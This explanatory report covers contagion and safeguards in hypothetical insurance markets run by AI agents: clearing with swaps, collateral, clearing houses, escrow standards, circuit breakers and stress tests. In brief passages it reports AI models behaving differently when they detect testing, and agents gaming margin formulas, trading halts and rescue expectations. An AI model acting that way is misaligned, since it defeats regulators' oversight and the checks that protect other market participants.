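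The models also mostly equate failure with insolvency, when debts exceed assets. But *Understanding Financial Contagion* (2025) points out that a debtor technically defaults when it misses a payment. A firm can run out of cash while the value of its assets is still in dispute, as AIG's collateral calls showed. An agent that must pay within minutes could fail this way more easily than a bank that has days to borrow.

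### Insurance against another agent's failure

Eisenberg and Noe's rule works when each debt is a fixed amount. Insurance against a late delivery qualifies, because once the delivery is late, the insurer's debt no longer depends on what other agents do. But the seller of a credit default swap on another agent owes more when that agent pays less, so nobody can calculate the debts before knowing the payments.

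Sometimes no set of payments is consistent. Suppose agent A has 5 and owes 10 to outsiders. Agent B owes A 5, and B's only asset is a swap on A with a face value of 10. If A paid only 60% of its debts, for example, the swap would pay B the missing 40% of the face value, which is 4. Assume also that the swap's seller can always pay and that an agent that fails loses half its assets. If A pays in full, the swap pays nothing, so B can't pay A, and A has only 5 to cover its debts of 10. If A fails, it pays at most half its debts, so the swap pays B at least 5, B pays A in full, and A has the 10 it needs to avoid failing.

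1. If A survives, the swap pays nothing. B can't pay A, which then has only 5 to cover its debts of 10, so A fails.
2. If A fails, it must have had less than 10, and it loses half of that. It therefore pays less than 5, and the swap pays B more than 5.
3. B can now pay A the full 5. That gives A the 10 it needs, so A survives.

A program that kept updating the payments would cycle without ever settling. If failure cost nothing, there would be a solution in which A pays 7.5 and the swap pays B 2.5, which B passes on to A. But even without failure costs, a computer may only be able to approximate the solution. In a six-bank example from *Clearing Financial Networks with Derivatives* (2023), two banks pay a fraction 1 − √c of their debts, where c is a number set by their assets. If c is one half, the fraction is about 29.3%, and its decimals never end or repeat.

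Schuldenzucker, Seuken and Battiston (2017), in *The Computational Complexity of Financial Networks with Credit Default Swaps*, proved that such problems can also be extremely hard to solve. When failure is costly, deciding whether any consistent set of payments exists is NP-complete. When failure costs nothing, a solution always exists, but finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete. Researchers know of no method that solves either problem quickly in every case, and even working out which banks will default is hard.

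Čertík (2026), in *Approximate clearing in financial networks with credit default swaps*, proved that calculating the payments stays PPAD-hard even if each bank's payment rate can be off by up to 25 percentage points from what the rule requires. A simple method works quickly once the allowed error is above about 28 points, but errors that large would make the results useless for paying claims. The problem is still hard for errors of up to about 15 points when one solvent bank sells every swap, so even a perfectly safe hub would not make the payments easy to calculate.

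These are worst-case results, and an ordinary market might be much easier. Schuldenzucker and colleagues traced the difficulty to "naked" swaps, whose owners have no matching loan to the firm named in the swap. B's swap on A is naked, because A owes B nothing. Without naked swaps, a solution always exists and a simple method can approximate it quickly. But Schuldenzucker and colleagues quote an estimate by New York's insurance superintendent that 80% of outstanding swaps were naked.

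Excess-of-loss reinsurance, which the Lloyd's syndicates sold each other, also makes one payment depend on others. *Impact of Contingent Payments on Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2018) covers insurance, reinsurance and swaps in a single framework that settles all claims simultaneously. An agent market that allowed all three would need something similar, rather than letting each agent calculate its own payments when a bill arrived.

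Regulators would find it difficult to test a market in advance if its clearing problem had no reliable answer. Schuldenzucker and colleagues note that a bank stress test may solve the problem many thousands of times, once for each imagined crisis. AI agents could sign new swaps between tests.

### What experiments with AI agents have covered

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published simulation in which AI agents hold claims on each other and one agent's default can ruin another. The insurers in Yuan and colleagues' simulation could leave claims unpaid, but they had no contracts with each other. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) uses language models as depositors who decide whether to withdraw money, in versions with one bank and with several. The depositors have claims on the banks but not on each other, so the study is a useful test of runs but doesn't test what happens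 when one AI-run insurer fails to pay another.

*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how a crisis spreads through a market of agents. Its agents send each other messages and trade in a shared market for 30 simulated days. In the main scenario, some agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, talking up an asset to sell it at a higher price. The market counts as collapsed if the harmful messages spread widely and either prices or the ability to trade is severely disrupted.

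Collapse was rare with few harmful agents, but became much more likely as their number rose through a narrow range. With 100 agents, it took about five harmful ones (4.7%) to make collapse as likely as not. With 2,000 agents, it took about 44, a smaller share (2.2%). Letting messages reach more agents lowered this threshold, while making agents more inclined to follow others hardly changed it. These results suggest that agent markets can have sharp tipping points, like those in the bank models. But the crisis spreads through messages and prices rather than unpaid debts, so the threshold can't be used to estimate how large an insurance hub can safely be.

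### What an agent market would need to measure

The most useful figures would be the hub's largest plausible loss and the capital of the hub and its clients. In the simplest models, losses spread if the hub's loss exceeds that capital and stop otherwise. But capital on an ordinary day is a poor guide for insurance, because an insurer's clients are usually suffering losses of their own when it fails, while a failed bank's creditors may be financially sound.

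When the hub with $60,000 fails in the five-agent pool, each client has about $4,850 of excess losses on its own share and roughly $4,400 in unpaid claims. A client with $10,000 of capital would survive an average failure of this kind. A client with $8,000 would not, although it could easily afford either loss alone. If it owed money to other agents, they would then take losses too.

The share of the hub's debts owed to other agents also matters, as does the order in which creditors get paid. Without knowing both, nobody could say whether Glasserman and Young's low limits apply. A regulator would also want to know how much value a typical failure destroys, how much of their money agents keep in the same assets, and how many swaps name other agents in the market. Overlapping assets and costly failures can make a loss spread even when capital looks sufficient.

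Some of this could be easier to collect from AI agents than from banks. In their survey *Contagion in Financial Networks*, Glasserman and Young write that regulators and market participants knew very little about who owed whom in the crisis of 2007–2009. Contracts on a public blockchain would be visible, but a record of payments doesn't show obligations that aren't due yet and, as with x402, may not identify the parties. If one firm secretly owned the hub and several of its clients, the same money might back all of them, and adding up their capital would make the market look much safer than it was.

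## Can collateral, clearing and automatic contracts prevent a collapse?

Designers could ensure that every hub in an agent market can pay what it owes, but only by requiring every insurer to lock up the full amount it might owe. Cheaper safeguards make defaults less likely and change who bears the loss when one happens. The evidence for these safeguards comes from theory, one simulation and a few failures of real clearing houses. Most proposals for supervising markets of AI agents are still untested.

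### What full collateral costs

The warehouse insurer has $50,000 of capital and charges $600 a week for a policy that pays $10,000. If it has to lock up every payout in advance, each policy takes the $600 premium plus $9,400 of its capital, so it can cover only five warehouses instead of 20. After the storm, those five get their full $10,000 each, but the other 15 have no cover. With no collateral or reinsurance, all 20 would be covered, but each would get only 31% of its $10,000.

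To cover all 20 policies, the insurer needs another $138,000. If investors want a return 10 percentage points a year above what the money earns while locked up, the insurer pays them about $265 a week, or $13 per policy. An insurer that can find such investors can afford full collateral because late deliveries are common and each policy lasts only a week.

Full collateral is most expensive for rare disasters, which are the risks most likely to ruin a hub. Suppose a policy pays $10,000 if a storm closes the port, and the chance of that is 1% a year. The average loss is $100, but locking up $10,000 for the year costs $1,000. The buyer therefore has to pay about $1,100, and most buyers would rather go without insurance.

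A cheaper rule would let insurers promise up to a fixed multiple of the capital they lock up. With a limit of four times, customers would get at least a quarter of their claims even if every policy had to pay out at once. Such a simple rule would fit the advice of the Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026). In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper he calls speculative, he argues that regulators who can't understand how AI agents make decisions should prefer strict, blunt rules, because agents will find the gaps in complicated ones.

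Either rule works only if the collateral keeps its value. If the insurer locks up $10,000 of a token that falls by 40%, the warehouse gets $6,000. A stablecoin should be safer, but if every insurer uses the same one, they all depend on its issuer.

### Paying as losses build up

Derivatives traders usually ask each other for less than full collateral. They pay initial margin as a deposit at the start of a contract, and variation margin regularly as the contract's value changes.

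Suppose an agent sells a credit default swap that pays $100,000 if a shipping company defaults. The seller deposits $15,000 as initial margin. When the company runs into trouble, a replacement swap would cost the buyer an extra $8,000, so the seller pays the buyer $8,000 as variation margin. The next day the extra cost rises to $20,000, and the seller can't pay the additional $12,000. The buyer takes the $12,000 from the deposit, buys a new swap elsewhere and returns the remaining $3,000.

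The seller has tied up only $23,000 instead of $100,000, and the buyer has lost nothing. But if the shipping company defaults overnight, before the seller pays any more margin, the buyer has $23,000 and is short $77,000. Margin protects well against gradual changes but badly against sudden ones, and most insurance losses are sudden. A delivery policy, for example, jumps in value from a few hundred dollars to $10,000 as soon as the delivery is late.

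Margin can also cause a default by draining a seller's cash while the final loss is still uncertain, as AIG's collateral calls did. Agents may also learn to exploit the formula that sets the deposit. Brunnermeier warns that an AI trading system with a limit on its Value-at-Risk could find strategies that appear low-risk by that measure but expose it to rare, very large losses. If the margin formula also ignored those losses, the most dangerous seller would have to deposit very little.

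### When clearing one kind of contract backfires

Two agents that owe each other money can reduce the amount at stake by netting, which means cancelling the debts against each other. *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?* (Duffie and Zhu, 2009) gives an example with two dealers. Dealer A would lose $100 million on credit default swaps if dealer B failed, while B would lose $150 million on interest-rate swaps if A failed. After netting, A owes B $50 million, which is the most either can lose.

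A central counterparty, or clearing house, stands between every buyer and seller, guarantees both sides, and nets debts among many participants. If A owes B $100 million, B owes C the same and C owes A the same, a clearing house can cancel all three debts. In the oil rig example from Lloyd's, netting could have reduced $470 million of reinsurance claims to $100 million of payments, although the same syndicates would still have borne the loss.

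However, a clearing house that handles only one kind of contract reduces the netting between pairs of dealers. If the two dealers move their credit default swaps to a clearing house but not their interest-rate swaps, the $100 million no longer offsets the $150 million. The most B can lose if A fails then rises from $50 million to $150 million.

Duffie and Zhu work out when the gain outweighs this cost. In their model, N participants trade K kinds of contract with each other. The amount each pair owes on each kind of contract is random, independent of the other amounts, and equally likely to run in either direction, and all the amounts have the same spread. Independent amounts partly cancel, so the typical size of a pair's net balance grows with the square root of K. Each participant has N − 1 partners, so its average exposure to them is proportional to (N − 1)√K.

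Clearing one kind of contract removes it from every pair's balance but creates a new balance with the clearing house, which combines N − 1 positions. Total exposure therefore falls only if:

(N − 1)√(K − 1) + √(N − 1) < (N − 1)√K

With two equal kinds of contract, clearing one of them helps only if there are at least seven participants. With four kinds, it takes at least 15. The formula gives these changes in average exposure:

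| Participants | Two kinds of contract, one cleared | Four kinds of contract, one cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +21% | +22% |
| 5 | +6% | +12% |
| 7 | −0.4% | +7% |
| 20 | −13% | −2% |
| 100 | −22% | −8% |

Clearing helps most when it covers the riskiest contracts. Eight dealers were then planning to clear credit default swaps in the United States. With that many dealers, clearing the swaps would reduce average counterparty exposure only if exposure on them was at least 88% of the exposure on everything else combined. With 26 dealers, the threshold was about 42%, and Duffie and Zhu doubted that the swaps reached even that.

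The basic result has held up in models closer to real markets. *Does central clearing reduce counterparty risk in realistic financial networks?* found that when a few dealers trade many kinds of contract, clearing one kind raises both the average exposure and its variance. In some intermediate cases, the average rises slightly but the variance falls, which makes exposures more predictable.

An agent market with thousands of participants would easily meet the threshold for participants, but it might have few offsetting positions to net. Duffie and Zhu assume that everyone is equally likely to owe or be owed money, while warehouse agents only buy cover. A clearing house would mainly reduce the exposures of intermediaries that buy cover from one agent and sell it to another. It would do little to reduce exposures to an insurer that has sold thousands of policies and bought no reinsurance.

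### How a clearing house becomes a hub

A clearing house absorbs losses in a fixed order. Suppose five insurers each deposit $40,000 of initial margin and pay $10,000 into a shared default fund, and the clearing house adds $5,000 of its own capital. One insurer then fails, owing $100,000.

| Who pays, in order | Amount | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| The failed insurer's initial margin | $40,000 | $60,000 |
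| The failed insurer's share of the default fund | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| The clearing house's own capital | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| The other four insurers' shares of the default fund | $40,000 | $5,000 |

To cover the last $5,000, the clearing house must ask its surviving members for more money or pay customers slightly less than they are due. Customers get at least 95% of their claims, compared with the 50% that the failed insurer's own deposits would have covered. But the other four insurers lose a combined $40,000 on contracts they never signed.

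This arrangement works best when members fail one at a time. If two of the five fail together and each owes $100,000, the clearing house has only $135,000 to pay $200,000. The three survivors lose their shares of the fund, and the customers are still $65,000 short. A fault in a model that all five insurers use could leave no survivors to share the loss.

A clearing house also concentrates exposure. In Duffie and Zhu's model, with ten participants and five equally risky kinds of contract, clearing one kind gives each participant 50% more exposure to the clearing house than to any other participant. Clearing houses have good reason to hold plenty of capital and margin, but Duffie and Zhu list failures in Paris in 1974, Kuala Lumpur in 1983 and Hong Kong in 1987.

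Several clearing houses would avoid reliance on one, but would undo much of the netting. Duffie and Zhu proved that if one clearing house reduces exposure, adding a second for the same kind of contract is never efficient. In the published version (2011), they add that separate clearing houses for different kinds of contract always create more exposure than a single one for all of them. Netting therefore works best with one clearing house for everything, which would also be the largest possible hub.

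Their measure leaves out the chance that one default causes another, which is the main reason to want a clearing house. It also treats a dollar of exposure to the clearing house as no safer than a dollar of exposure to a dealer. The results are therefore a good guide to how much money is at stake but of little use for predicting whether a market will collapse.

Kubitza, Getmansky Sherman and Pelizzon found that when the whole market is under stress, traders whose positions all point in the same direction face substantially more counterparty risk with a clearing house than without one, mainly because they pay a larger share of other members' losses. Traders with balanced positions benefit. In an insurance market, intermediaries have balanced positions, while the insurers that keep the risk do not. Clearing could therefore protect the intermediaries at the expense of those insurers.

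A clearing house sees every contract it handles, so it can stop an insurer from selling more cover than it can pay out. That would prevent the overselling that Acharya and Bisin described, as long as the insurer can't sell further policies outside the clearing house.

### Escrow and insurance for agents' work

The Agentic Risk Standard, which *Quantifying Trust* proposes, applies some of these ideas to tasks that AI agents carry out for people. The paper follows a user who wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

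1. The user's assistant and the exchange agent agree on a $2 fee and sign the terms. Every later step refers to the signed version, so neither side can change it.
2. The user puts the fee into escrow, where a third party holds it until the job is finished.
3. An underwriter (the party that insures the job) asks the user for a premium of 20 cents and the exchange agent for $1 of collateral.
4. If both pay, the exchange agent receives the $10. The user's assistant has to approve this, along with either the user or the underwriter. If either side refuses the terms, the user can still go ahead without insurance.
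5. The exchange agent submits a bank receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the signed terms. If all is well, the agent gets its fee and its collateral back.
6. If the job has failed, the user gets the fee back and can make a claim. The underwriter pays the loss up to an agreed limit.

Jobs that don't put the user's own money at risk, such as making a slide deck, need only the escrow. The design is sensible for small jobs because a dishonest exchange agent can't collect its fee and may lose its collateral. But the standard doesn't require the underwriter to lock up any money, and a separate reserve account for paying claims is optional. If one underwriter insured most of the market, the standard would protect users from every other agent but not from that underwriter.

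*Quantifying Trust* tests the standard in a simulation of 5,000 jobs with an average 15% chance of failing. The median job puts about $55 of the user's money at risk. Users buy insurance if they expect to lose more than the premium. The underwriter demands more collateral for riskier jobs, and agents refuse more often when it demands more.

When the underwriter charged exactly its expected payout, users bought cover for 45% of jobs and their average loss fell by 61%, not counting premiums. The underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. With a 10% safety margin on top of the expected payout, it finished with $3,419. When the underwriter doubled the premium, users bought cover for only 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%.

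The paper is right that an underwriter needs a safety margin, but the debt it takes as proof is weak evidence. By the paper's formulas, an underwriter with no margin breaks even on average, so it lost money here only because of the random draws. The better reason for a margin is that a run of losses will eventually ruin an underwriter that has limited capital and only breaks even on average.

The underwriter did far worse when it misjudged the risk. In the most extreme test, it rated every job as perfectly safe and charged nothing. Users insured 82% of jobs, and the underwriter ended up $67,483 in debt. Users' losses fell by as much as 91% in tests of this kind, but the simulation counts every insured claim as paid, even when the underwriter has no money left. In reality, many of those users would have received nothing.

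The simulation also assumes that jobs fail independently, so it doesn't test a shared fault. If 100 average jobs failed at once because of a faulty model, users would lose about $11,200. Without collateral from the agents, that loss would be more than the underwriter earned at any of the safety margins tested.

### What automatic enforcement can and can't do

Lending programs on a blockchain hold collateral and sell it automatically if its value falls too far. Suppose an agent borrows $70 against tokens worth $100, and the program sells the tokens if their value drops to $80. If it finds a buyer at that price, the lender gets the full $70 back without a court or the borrower's cooperation.

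Automatic sales become riskier when many borrowers pledge the same token as collateral. Suppose ten agents have such loans, the first triggering a sale when the token falls to 95 cents, the second at 94 cents, and so on down to 86 cents. If each sale lowers the price by one cent, a fall to 95 cents triggers all ten sales in turn and the price ends at 85 cents. If each sale lowers the price by only half a cent, the first sale doesn't trigger a second. A small difference in the number of buyers can therefore determine whether automatic sales protect lenders or start a crash.

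A program also cannot sell at a price that buyers no longer offer. If hackers exploit a token and it loses 60% of its value before anybody can react, the collateral in the first example is worth $40 and the lender loses $30. Selling within milliseconds, as the automated tools in CoinMarketCap's example did, helps those who sell first, but whoever still holds the token bears the loss.

Insurance contracts need information as well as money. Pact Network can refund failed requests automatically because a program can easily detect that a server has timed out. But someone has to report whether a lorry has reached a warehouse, because a program can't detect it, and a false report would trigger a payment just as automatically.

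### Keeping agent markets partly separate

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest limiting how far a crisis among AI agents can spread to everyone else. They describe markets of AI agents as a "sandbox economy" and ask how easily money and crises can cross its boundary. They expect a large and very open sandbox economy to develop by accident unless people design something else.

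One of the proposals from Tomašev and colleagues is a separate currency for agents, with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money. Losses from agents that bet only against each other would then stay inside the agent economy, because a ruined agent would lose tokens that nobody outside had relied on. They acknowledge that a completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents have to deal with people and ordinary businesses.

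Insurance shows why the boundary is hard to maintain. After the storm, the retailers behind the 20 warehouses owe their customers $200,000 in ordinary money. If the exchange lets out $50,000 a day, the last retailer waits four days for its money, even if the insurer has paid every claim. The limit gives the authorities time to deal with a panic, but it could also cause a retailer with bills due the next day to default.

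Getting firms to accept such limits would also be hard. Tomašev and colleagues point out that no single actor controls how open the economy is. A firm gains customers by connecting its agents to ordinary markets, but everyone bears the added risk of a crisis.

Brunnermeier proposes separating markets by speed, with one venue for fast AI trading and another for slow, simple orders. If the AI venue fails, people can still trade in the slow one, and regulators can temporarily let essential business move there. Keeping the slow venue open would also preserve human skills that might otherwise disappear. He compares this to keeping cash available, which was useful when card payments failed in the Iberian blackout of April 2025.

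For insurance, the fallback would need its own capital as well as its own staff, because a human-run insurer that had bought reinsurance from the failed AI hub would be in trouble too. If people normally handled only 5% of policies, they couldn't take over the other 95% in a day, so a regulator would have to decide in advance which customers to serve first.

### Stopping the market

Circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, have helped contain sudden crashes in stock markets. In the example of the ten borrowers, a halt at 90 cents would stop the automatic sales after the fifth and give buyers time to arrive. If none came, the sales would continue when the market reopened.

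Brunnermeier thinks AI traders could learn to exploit trading halts. They might rush to sell just before one, trigger one to lock out their rivals, or take positions for the reopening. He is even more sceptical of a "kill switch" that would turn off all AI trading, because it would cut off trades that protect other firms and remove many of the market's buyers and sellers when they were most needed.

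A halt is also less useful for insurance than for trading, because it can stop a price from falling but can't make a late delivery arrive on time or add to an insurer's capital. If it stops payments as well as trades, it could cause defaults.

Another option is to require a person to approve large transactions. That could stop an agent from signing one enormous contract, but Brunnermeier notes that people who have to approve too many requests start approving everything. Thousands of policies, each too small to need approval, could also add up to an enormous obligation. And if the reviewer can't understand why the agent wants to make a trade, approval mainly determines who gets blamed if the trade goes wrong.

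### Finding shared risks in advance

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers and reinsurers track their exposure to advanced AI across all their policies and estimate what a catastrophe would cost. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so the largest must supply more than a quarter. If an insurer's customers matched the market, at least that share of its policies would depend on one supplier.

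Such a map would have shown the insurer with 200 retail customers and $500,000 of capital that half of its customers relied on one model, and that a fault in that model could cost $1 million. The insurer could then have raised more capital or sold fewer policies to customers who relied on that model.

One insurer's map can't show how much risk other insurers have passed to the same reinsurer. Suppose ten insurers each have $100,000 of exposure to the same model and pass half of it to one reinsurer. None of them looks dangerous alone, but the reinsurer could owe $500,000 in a day. Trout and colleagues suggest that the Council of Lloyd's track exposure across its whole market, which could reveal this concentration if everyone reported their reinsurance.

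A good map of shared risks can also lead insurers to stop covering them. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude shared risks that they can't yet insure, such as the failure of an AI model's supplier. Such exclusions protect insurers but leave their customers to bear the losses.

### Testing the market before it fails

Regulators could also run stress tests, which estimate what would happen to firms in an imagined crisis. Brunnermeier proposes a scenario in which a widely used AI model fails, is hacked or suddenly becomes unavailable. Banks would have to show that they could switch to another model or an older version and keep essential services running. For insurers, the test should also include the claims that the same failure would cause, because an insurer could switch models in an hour and still be unable to pay them.

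Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a committee of the UK Parliament has called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system by the end of 2026. They note that regulators designed their existing tools for crises that people cause, not for ones that arise from agents reacting to each other.

UK law also lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the financial system. A designated AI company would have to assess its own risks each year and take part in tests. Reed and colleagues expect the first designations of major AI providers by the end of 2026. They warn that foreign governments may object to British rules for their companies, and they doubt that regulators have the expertise to combine information from banks and AI companies into a picture of the whole system.

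Testing how the agents behave is harder than testing their finances. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which AI models acted differently when they had signs of monitoring or testing. An agent that sells cautiously in a test might therefore take more risk afterwards. A regulator can reduce this problem by checking the agent's actual contracts and capital, but the results can be very difficult to calculate when contracts depend on each other's defaults.

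### Who pays for the largest losses

Some disasters would be too large for any insurer to cover with its own capital. Trout and colleagues suggest several ways to pay for them, including catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds put up the full payout in advance and earn interest on it, but lose their money if a named disaster happens. This form of full collateral can be cheaper if many investors each take a small share. If they accepted an extra return of 3% a year instead of 10%, the $10,000 policy on the port would cost about $400 instead of $1,100. The policy would not need a hub, and the money would already be available when the storm came.

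Trout and colleagues also propose that AI developers insure each other through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. But there are so few major developers that one very large loss could exhaust the fund, and the other developers might face similar claims at the same time.

The government is the last resort. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. They compare such a withdrawal to the collapse of terrorism insurance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the lack of cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. A government guarantee could keep cover available, but taxpayers would then bear the largest losses.

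The prospect of a government rescue could also encourage hubs to take more risk. Brunnermeier argues that AI agents may become good at predicting when the authorities will step in and at positioning themselves to be rescued. Customers would also have less reason to be careful, because a warehouse agent that expects the government to pay can buy the cheapest policy without checking the insurer's capital.
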